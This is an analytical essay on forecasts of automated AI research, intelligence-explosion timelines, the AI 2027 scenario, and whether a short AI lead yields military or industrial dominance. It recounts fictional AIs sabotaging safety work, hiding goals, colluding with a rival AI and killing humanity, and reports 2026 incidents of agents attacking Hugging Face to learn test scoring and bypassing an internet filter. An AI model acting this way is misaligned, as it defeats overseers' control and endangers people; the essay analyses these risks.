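Interviews can show why people give the answers they do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. Seven of the 25 had written papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight came through conference workshops, and ten came through recommendations and personal contacts. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. People who had thought hard about an intelligence explosion, whatever their view of it, were far more likely to be in this group than in a random sample.

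Twenty of the 25 researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described much the same path: AI becomes very good at programming, then works more and more independently, and eventually does research. Their predictions about what would happen after that diverged. One researcher compared the start of self-improvement to an event horizon beyond which he couldn't see. Another thought the change was already happening gradually, and that people were wrong to imagine a switch that somebody will one day turn on.

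Only two participants dismissed recursive self-improvement outright. But in 16 of the interviews, participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, most often a shortage of computing power, which came up in 11. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good ideas for it, and many expected the latter to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. A later experiment with AI agents by Kirgis and colleagues also suggests this.

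The clearest split was between company researchers and academics. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected it to need new breakthroughs. Company researchers said they had watched sceptical arguments fail year after year. Sceptics answered that companies which depend on investors have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Academics who believe in automated research also tend to leave universities for the companies, and one academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers see unreleased systems, which gives their views on programming and experiments some extra weight, but this gives them no special insight into whether returns to research will hold up once AI does all of it.

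Field and colleagues interviewed 25 hand-picked people, a sample that couldn't have supplied a reliable estimate of takeoff length, and the study wasn't designed to collect one. The interviews are more useful for showing what participants feared. In 18 of them, participants said that automated research would amplify every other risk from AI, and in 17 that it would advance too fast for people to understand or control. In six, participants raised the concentration of power in whoever automated research first. The paper doesn't list war between countries among the recurring fears.

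### Forecasts of catastrophe, and their deadlines

Surveys of AI researchers include questions about disaster, but these usually have a distant deadline or none. In 2023, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In the 2024 round, the median for this question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

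These figures depend heavily on who answers. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the question beforehand, and the mean answer was 50.5%.

AI Impacts gave some respondents a version of the question that covered only the next hundred years. According to its *FAQ*, all versions got similar answers. Perhaps researchers think that if AI destroys us, it will do so within a century. Or perhaps they have a general sense of the danger, such as 5%, and give that number whatever the deadline is. If so, we shouldn't expect them to distinguish carefully between disaster within one year of superintelligence and disaster within ten.

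A survey by the publication Cybernews in October 2026 used a much shorter deadline. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% of the 103 researchers surveyed found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Respondents could give these answers without expecting a catastrophe to happen. The sample was also small, and 26.2% of respondents believed that self-improving AI of this kind already existed.

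The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 defined a catastrophe more exactly, as an event that killed at least 10% of humanity within five years. Over several months, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks debated and revised their forecasts. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster at about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and about 0.4%.

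Those numbers give a rough ceiling on the chance that an intelligence explosion would lead to an AI catastrophe within a year. Such a catastrophe can't be more likely than all AI catastrophes this century combined. Suppose the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2100 is 40%, a figure invented for illustration. If every AI catastrophe came within a year of the explosion, the chance of catastrophe given an explosion would be 12 ÷ 40 = 30% on the AI experts' figure, and about 5% on the superforecasters'. It would be lower if some catastrophes came later or without an explosion.

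That ceiling may not include war. The tournament had a separate question about nuclear catastrophe, and it isn't clear whether forecasters would have counted a nuclear war that began over AI under nuclear weapons, AI or both.

In a later project, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss their disagreement for weeks. Their views hardly converged. By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the median sceptic put it at about 0.1%. But when asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group put the chance at about 40% and the sceptics at about 30%. A good part of their dispute was therefore about how soon such outcomes would occur.

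Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found something similar in *Why They Disagree*, which used language models to break down arguments from a popular interview podcast. They compared the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now, but they differ on how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the arguments they gave may not be the ones that originally convinced them.

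In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, several well-known forecasters predicted catastrophe within months. They included Paul Christiano, even though he had made the best-known case for a slow takeoff. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

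But "reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%, and Christiano's six months start in November 2026, however far AI research has advanced by then. Mother Jones calls expecting disaster this soon an outlier view even among people who work on AI safety, most of whom think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, describes a conflict soon after the feedback loop, but instead of a war between states, it is one in which AI systems invent new weapons and easily overpower humanity.

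None of these surveys, panels or tournaments included a question on how likely war is within a fixed time of an intelligence explosion. Any precise figure for that risk is therefore someone's own judgement, even if it is presented alongside survey results.

### Would good forecasters be good at this?

Superforecasters have the best records, but they earned them on other kinds of question, predicting things like elections, ceasefires and oil prices, mostly within about a year. They could look up how often similar events had happened, and they soon learned whether they were right. There has never been an intelligence explosion, so they have no such frequency to look up for takeoff speed.

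Their recent record on AI is also poor. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who took "in six months" from a company head to mean six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. He says he underestimated progress too.

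The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. Its spring 2026 survey contains an odd example. When the survey began, AI could complete software tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability, by METR's measure. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Yet the median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only one and a quarter doublings, so the two medians together imply that each doubling would then take more than two years. Superforecasters expected AI to reach eight hours in 2028. At the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 4.2 months per doubling, it would do so in early 2027.

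Some of the experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. But people often struggle to accept what steady exponential growth implies, and the resulting error would be much larger if growth accelerated. Anyone who makes this error would tend to underestimate how fast a takeoff could be.

The record of the most bullish forecasters is not enough reason to believe them, because someone who always predicts faster progress will look right for as long as progress is fast. Predicting a benchmark score also takes different knowledge from predicting whether a frightened government will order an attack. A company head who is good at predicting benchmark scores may be bad at predicting wars, and a superforecaster with a good record on wars may misjudge how quickly AI will give anyone a reason to start one.

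The institute tested part of this once many of the 2022 tournament's short-term questions had been resolved. It found no clear link between people's accuracy on those questions and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. Picking out the best short-term forecasters would therefore not have settled the disagreement about the long term.

Even for the more modest question of when AGI will arrive, the field has no resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report whose first draft came largely from language models. They add that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

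A question about war after an intelligence explosion would be harder still to score. If the explosion never came, nobody would learn whether the forecast was good. If it came once and no war followed, that outcome would be consistent with either a 5% or a 60% forecast of war. Forecasters would also have little to gain from correctly predicting a catastrophe that killed them or shut down the forecasting platform.

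Conditional questions that cover shorter periods would be easier to check. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a forecast changes under different policies or diplomatic conditions. For example, a platform could ask, "If an independent auditor confirms that AI has made research at some company five times as fast, will the United States or China publicly threaten the other's data centres within a year?" Forecasters could learn within a few years whether they were right, and they would have to consider AI and governments together.

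## The AI 2027 scenario and its calendar

*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes an interval between superintelligence and catastrophe, which no survey has produced. It is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

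The group chose 2027 because it was the most likely single year in its forecasts. The members' median dates were somewhat later, as they clarified in a November 2025 note. They also thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so a year's events might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

### Two endings

In the story, AI helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster by early 2026. In March 2027 its model Agent-3 can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. By September its successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

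Agent-4 also has goals that nobody intended. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks but couldn't distinguish honest claims from claims that only looked honest, except in a few subjects where claims could be checked. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, but no proof. In October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model, with DeepCent only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the "race" ending and 6–4 to slow down in the "slowdown" ending.

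| Event | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates coding | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| AI can do all AI research | August 2027 | August 2027 |
| The committee votes | October 2027 | October 2027 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| The US and China make a deal | 2029 | July 2028 |
| Outcome | AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030 | People survive, under a world government that the US controls |

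In the race ending, superintelligence arrives nine months after automated coding and four months after automated research. About two and a half years later, the AI starts killing people by releasing engineered pathogens in major cities. But the AI Futures Project describes December 2027 as probably the last month when people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The lasting loss of human control therefore comes at almost the same time as superintelligence, without a war or any deaths, and hardly anyone in the story notices.

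In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and returns to models that reason in plain English, which people can check. This delays superintelligence by only four months, because DeepCent keeps going. On Daniel Filan's podcast (2026, *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*), Lifland said the group had tried to write a longer slowdown but couldn't make the necessary international politics realistic. He agreed that humanity gets luckier in this ending than it should expect to.

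### Why the AI waits

In the race ending, OpenBrain is using Agent-5 by December 2027. Agent-4 has secretly designed Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. People could still switch Agent-5 off if it attempted a coup, so it makes itself indispensable instead. It advises members of Congress and generals, then directs the construction of factories that produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Its rival, DeepCent's AI, also has unintended goals. In 2029 the two systems arrange for a joint successor, Consensus-1, to replace them both. Consensus-1 does not kill people until mid-2030, when its robots can operate without them and people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

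Filan asked why something so capable would need two years. Lifland answered that the AI loses little by waiting. It believes people are very unlikely to take back control, and it wants to be extremely sure that it can survive without them. The expansion of the universe puts a few more galaxies out of reach every year, but Lifland considers this loss too small to matter, though some writers argue that it would make such an AI hurry. He also admitted that the group hadn't thought much about the exact timing. The two and a half years are therefore one of the least worked-out numbers in the scenario, although they matter a great deal for how soon mass death would follow superintelligence.

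The reasoning is sound for an AI whose position is secure. Someone has to run the power stations and chip factories, so an AI that killed the workers too early could destroy itself. Waiting too long would be easier to correct than striking too soon.

An AI that expected people to discover or replace it would have an incentive to act early instead of waiting. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in a footnote that an AI might try to escape from its data centre if it couldn't make its successor share its goals, and that escaped copies could act faster and more aggressively. Lifland mentioned another writer's scenario in which an AI releases a pathogen early, then offers vaccines only to countries that agree to help it. That plan requires far fewer robots, so it could happen much sooner.

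Competition could also make waiting dangerous. OpenBrain has no close American rival in the original story, but two competitors are only one month behind it in the AI Futures Project's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). An AI in that position couldn't count on two undisturbed years unless it first made a deal with the rival AIs.

Even a successful takeover might not end in extinction. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, partly because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. Many of his co-authors put it close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

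### A contest with China, but no war

In AI 2027, the rivalry between the United States and China makes nearly every step towards an AI takeover easier. In February 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. The US responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. The theft keeps DeepCent close behind OpenBrain, which gives OpenBrain's leaders a reason to continue when the warning signs appear. In 2028, Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons and that they need AI-run weapons in response, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing.

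Both governments consider force. In August 2027 the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. Chinese hawks want to move against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. In November China's leader, who fears that American AI could overthrow his government, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development, but the American president turns him down.

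Neither ending leads to war, though the slowdown ending comes closer. In December 2027, China considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. Two months later, OpenBrain's AI warns the president that trying to win outright could provoke a war, possibly a nuclear one, but he chooses that strategy anyway. The danger passes in July 2028, when the two countries' AIs negotiate a treaty and agree to build a new AI to enforce it. Both countries begin replacing their chips with ones that can run only this AI. Once most chips in both countries run it, a government that wanted to attack would first have to overcome the AI running much of its own infrastructure.

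China's restraint in the race ending is hard to explain. Its leader believes he is about to lose everything, the other side has refused to negotiate, and he still has nuclear weapons. Yet more than a year passes before the deal, and he doesn't attack. The AI Futures Project does regard war as a real possibility. In a list of takeaways, it writes that the race will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender".

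The absence of war from the story is therefore weak evidence that war is unlikely. Lifland explained to Filan that a writer who picks the most likely event for each month ends up with too few dramatic events. If the chance of a great-power war were 3% in each of the 30 months after superintelligence, such a writer would leave war out every month, even though the chance of at least one war over the whole period would be about 60%.

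AI 2027 describes a fast takeoff and a loss of control over AI, and people who cite it as a prediction of world war have misread it. If it is right about the deal, superintelligence could prevent such a war, though in the race ending the peace benefits only the AIs.

### How a century of research fits into a year

The interval between automated coding and superintelligence comes from a separate forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, divide the path into steps. For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need with a fixed supply of chips and no help from AI. They then estimate how much AI speeds up the work at the start and end of the step, and assume the speed-up grows in between.

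| Step | Time for human researchers alone (median) | Speed-up from AI over the step |
|---|---|---|
| From automated coding to automated research | 4 years | 5 to 25 times |
| From there to an AI vastly better than the best human AI researchers | 19 years | 25 to 250 times |
| From there to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times |

The 19-year step would take nine months if AI made research 25 times as fast throughout, and four weeks if it made research 250 times as fast. The speed-up grows during the step, so the forecast is about four months. The median times for human researchers add up to 118 years. With the AI speed-ups, the forecast total is 13 months, with superintelligence arriving in April 2028. In the race ending, it arrives four months earlier. If all the speed-ups were half as large, the takeoff would last twice as long.

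Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for bottlenecks. They guessed that automated coders would write code about a hundred times as fast but make research as a whole only five times as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for results. The figure of 25 rests mostly on surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical situations. These methods are sensible, but the numbers are still guesses, as Kokotajlo and Lifland more or less conceded in a disclaimer they added in December 2025.

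The AI 2027 forecast is very uncertain. Its 80% interval for how long human researchers alone would take to complete the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Its estimate of "about a year" should be quoted with the 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence, which runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100 if AI automates coding in March 2027.

The forecast also has a much faster speedup than the calculation by Chan and colleagues, in which research takes 17 months after full automation to become ten times as fast as today. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that research will be 25 times as fast when AI can do all of it, and 250 times as fast about four months later. Much of the difference comes from the starting point, since Chan and colleagues leave out any initial jump in speed.

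The AI Futures Project replaced both its timelines and takeoff models in December 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. A few months later, Lifland's median for the time from automated coding to superintelligence was two years, compared with about one year in the original forecast, and he gave a one-in-five chance of more than ten. Part of the increase may come from measuring from an earlier point, because the new model's "automated coder" is a less demanding milestone than the old "superhuman coder".

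### The curve that reached infinity

In June 2025, a blogger who writes as titotal published the most detailed technical criticism, which concerned the model for when AI would automate coding. One version of that model extrapolated METR's time horizons by assuming that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then, however short it is at the start.

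This makes the data almost irrelevant. Suppose coding is automated when AI can manage tasks that take a person ten working years. The curve reaches that point in about 37 months from a starting horizon of 15 minutes. Starting from one second, a horizon 900 times shorter, takes only five months longer. If the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months, the shorter starting horizon would add almost four years.

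Titotal also objected that the curve on a widely shared graph did not come from the model it was supposed to illustrate. The group accepted this. It announced in July 2025 that changes to the forecast had moved the median back by a year and a half, and in December it replaced the graph with a trajectory that the model had produced. Lifland told Filan that titotal had made some good points and that another critic, Peter Johnson, had found problems earlier. But he rejected the broader criticism that this kind of forecasting isn't worth doing.

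The criticism seriously weakens the case for 2027 as a date. It is less damaging to the estimate of nine months between automated coding and superintelligence, which comes from the other model, though that model has its own weaknesses. Lifland said more readers had focused on the dates than the group expected, but he thought many of them had rightly come to accept that AI could advance quickly.

### How the calendar compares with events

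*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the group's own assessment from early 2026, found that progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the scenario's pace from April 2025 onwards, automated coding would arrive around March 2028 and superintelligence in spring 2029.

The members' forecasts also moved later, then earlier again. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out and 2030 by early 2026, though he still gave it about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. At that point Lifland's median was 2035 for AGI and 2036 for superintelligence. In its later update, the group forecast that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. These forecasts moved so much within a year and a half that they are better evidence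 of uncertainty than of any particular date.

Whether the scenario is on schedule also depends on what is measured. AI 2027 suggested that by March 2027 AI might complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people years. If the recent trend continues, the limit that month will instead be tasks that take people about nine hours.

However, AI may already be speeding up research more than the scenario predicted. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and twice as fast by the end of the year. AI 2027 attributes about half of all AI progress to algorithms, so overall progress would be 1.25 to 1.5 times as fast. METR's study of Anthropic implies that AI made overall progress there about 1.7 times as fast. If that uncertain estimate is roughly right, AI can speed up research substantially while its time horizon is still measured in hours, and a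 takeoff may not require the years-long horizon in the scenario.

### Who slows down

In *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, the group assumed that neither governments nor companies would deliberately slow AI development, and that no catastrophe such as a nuclear war would interrupt it. The assumption about companies proved false in the summer of 2026.

The first pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face, which the company disclosed on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how their test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

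OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

A broader pause came in September. An agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and announced that it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links the pause to this incident, but the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites over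 the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Some company leaders wanted to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment. The AI Futures Project had published its own plan in July. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan recommends a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, so that developing superintelligence would take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one.

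These events count against the simple view that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down more than a year before the committee in the scenario votes, when their AI was much weaker than the scenario's and rivals were close behind. The real warnings were also harder to dismiss than the fictional ones. The evidence against Agent-4 is only circumstantial because it hides its intentions so well, while the real agents of 2026 broke into other people's computers and left records.

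But the pauses were short and partial, and the rest of the industry kept going. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, within a week of OpenAI's September pause. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, so the assumption about governments still held in the United States. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In the scenario, OpenBrain's leaders use much the same argument when DeepCent is two months behind.

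Pausing also means giving up more progress as research accelerates. In 2026, a company that stopped for two weeks lost perhaps a month of progress at the old pace. Agent-4 makes a year of algorithmic progress every week, so the same pause would lose two years of it. If the AI were as deceptive as Agent-4, a committee deciding whether to pause would also have less proof that a pause was needed.

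## Whether a lead of months would give a decisive military advantage

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders are afraid of losing a two-month lead. That lead matters so much only if a small lead in AI can become a large lead in weapons. The best-known argument that it can is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024.

According to the unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected AI that could do any remote job by about 2027 and vastly superhuman AI about a year later. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would then design weapons day and night, taking the country that owned them through a century of military technology in less than a decade. He compares this to an army that starts with horses and trenches, gets modern tanks a couple of years later, and has supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that.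 Robots would also take over factory work, so the leading country would produce far more weapons than anyone else.

### The Gulf War as a yardstick

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its soldiers had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and better tank sights for fighting at night and in dust storms. By his figures, the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks.

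He says a lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's, and that a couple of years would mean complete dominance, even over a country with nuclear weapons. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, he thinks it "plausible" that "mere months" would be enough.

His numbers support the first claim. A century of progress in ten years is ten times the normal pace, so a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. At that pace, a six-month lead equals only five years, and rival powers have often been further apart than that. The US put its F-22 stealth fighter into service in 2005 and China put its J-20 into service in 2017, yet few people think the US could have conquered China in the years between. For a six-month lead to equal 25 years of ordinary progress, military technology would have to advance fifty times as fast as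 normal, or a century every two years.

So the claim about months can't be justified by a general lead in technology. Aschenbrenner supports it with what the first superintelligences might do before they were widely deployed. They might hack a whole military and shut it down, direct small drone swarms that threaten every enemy leader, or design pathogens.

The Gulf War is also a poor example of speed. The coalition took more than five months to move its forces into place, then bombed Iraq for over five weeks before the ground war started. The weapons had taken much longer to develop. The F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, and the US Air Force received the last one in 1990.

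The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's losses were so low because its new weapons met an army that made serious mistakes, such as digging its tanks in badly. US Marines in older tanks also had very low losses, so technology wasn't the only reason for the result. Even though Iraq had no nuclear weapons, the winners couldn't impose their will completely, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

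Aschenbrenner wants the leader to be far enough ahead to use some of its lead for safety, for instance by pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. That pause would use up the whole of a six-month lead. He also thinks China could erase an American lead by stealing a finished model. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders might not know whether such a theft had succeeded.

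### From ideas to factories

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of growth that might follow an intelligence explosion. In a technology explosion, discoveries and inventions come much faster for a long time. In an industrial explosion, the physical economy grows much faster because robots build factories that build more robots.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in a decade. It illustrates that pace by replaying the last hundred years at ten times the speed, starting in 1925. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.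 People and institutions wouldn't speed up with the technology, so they would make more mistakes.

Their calculation uses the same kind of growth equation as the models of AI research. Ideas get harder to find much faster in technology as a whole than in software, so making a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold in that time. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or nearly ten-million-fold over the decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment, but the projected growth is still nearly 1,000 times larger than that.

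In a footnote, they consider the possibility that extra researchers soon run out of work to do in parallel. Ten million times as much effort would then make progress only about 13 times as fast, and they concede that the case would no longer be clear, especially if ideas also get harder to find.

The century of progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe is also an average across all fields. They say it could happen without any progress in medicine if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advanced enough. A country could therefore make a century of progress by that measure while its ability to detect submarines improved only slightly.

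A lead in AI software would produce a smaller lead in research that also depends on laboratories. Suppose the fifty-fold gap in software efficiency on Chan and colleagues' 17-month path gives the leader fifty times as much thinking as its rival but no more laboratories. With the exponents that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, the leader's research goes about eight times as fast (50^0.525 ≈ 7.8). That is still a very large advantage, but the leader would then have to build what it designs.

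In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect the physical economy to take off later and more slowly than AI software. Once a company has trained an AI, it can run millions of copies, but making millions of robots takes years. At first, AI would direct human workers through phones and cameras, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the physical work and build more robots. In the last stage, tiny machines would build things almost atom by atom.

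Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could multiply at first by comparing the value US factories add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. The value added is about half as large. If factories used all of it to make more buildings and equipment, they would double their stock in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that to one.

Their other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. But expanding production also requires new robot factories, which cost more to build quickly, so they again estimate about a year. At the end of their appendix, however, they write that the first doublings would take "a few years".

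Later doublings would take less time, because robots get cheaper as factories make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, a thousandfold increase takes a little over four years. If the first doubling takes three years, the same increase takes about thirteen years. They think the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks, as populations of fruit flies and rats do, but a lead of a few months would end long before that.

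Damon Binder reaches a similar figure in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Using official data on what 402 American industries buy from one another, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year without any new technology. Reaching that rate would take time, because today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services and has too few of the machines that make other machines. He expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second time.

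*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* estimates faster growth, with a doubling every four to eight months once builders choose methods that suit robots. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* suspected advanced chip production would be hard to double every year, but still expected a pretty fast industrial explosion.

Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A six-month head start would mean only about 1.4 times the production at that rate, or about 2.8 times if output doubled every four months. Even that advantage would come only after the slow first years.

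Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, examine the obstacles more closely. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The world's current supply of precision gears for robot joints would limit them to about 500,000 a year, even if all of it went to humanoids. If demand soared at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. These estimates assume that ordinary people run the expansion, so they may underestimate what superintelligent managers could achieve.

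They find that a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, but two years or more in most Western countries. This could reverse a short lead. Suppose an American company reaches superintelligence six months before a Chinese one, and each country starts building robot factories as soon as its company gets there. If building takes 24 months in the US and nine in China, the Chinese factories open nine months earlier. The US might avoid this by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to human-level AI and still achieve industrial dominance.

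The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree most sharply with all these forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people to adopt it, and they argue that different things limit the speed of each step. Developers of self-driving cars, for instance, had to gather experience on real roads gradually, since mistakes there can kill people.

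Binder replies to this kind of argument that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years but not prevent it. He calls the delay a rounding error, given that nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is a good answer to the question of whether the economy will be transformed this century. But if one country is only six months ahead, a delay of a few years gives its rival time to catch up. MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow for a lag of a few years before more research effort produces new technology.

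Narayanan and Kapoor's history may be a poor guide to a world with superintelligence, because people did the adapting in all their examples. Binder compares AI workers to newly arrived skilled labourers, who can start work without a new factory layout. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis. Armies usually test new weapons for years, but in wartime they often accept ones that are barely ready. Ukraine's makers of small attack drones started out in workshops, and Denain and Rivière report that production passed two million a year.

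An analysis from RAND gives much slower growth than Binder does. It compares AI that only assists people with AI that can replace them completely, and finds that the second kind adds an average of 3.8 percentage points to yearly economic growth. After ten years, that would make an economy a little over 40% larger. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Binder measures physical output instead of its market value, which could fall as goods became cheaper. But the difference in measures can't fully explain such a large gap.

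| Source | What has to happen | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | A century of military technology | Less than ten years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of technology of all kinds | Ten years or less, perhaps after a lag of a few years |
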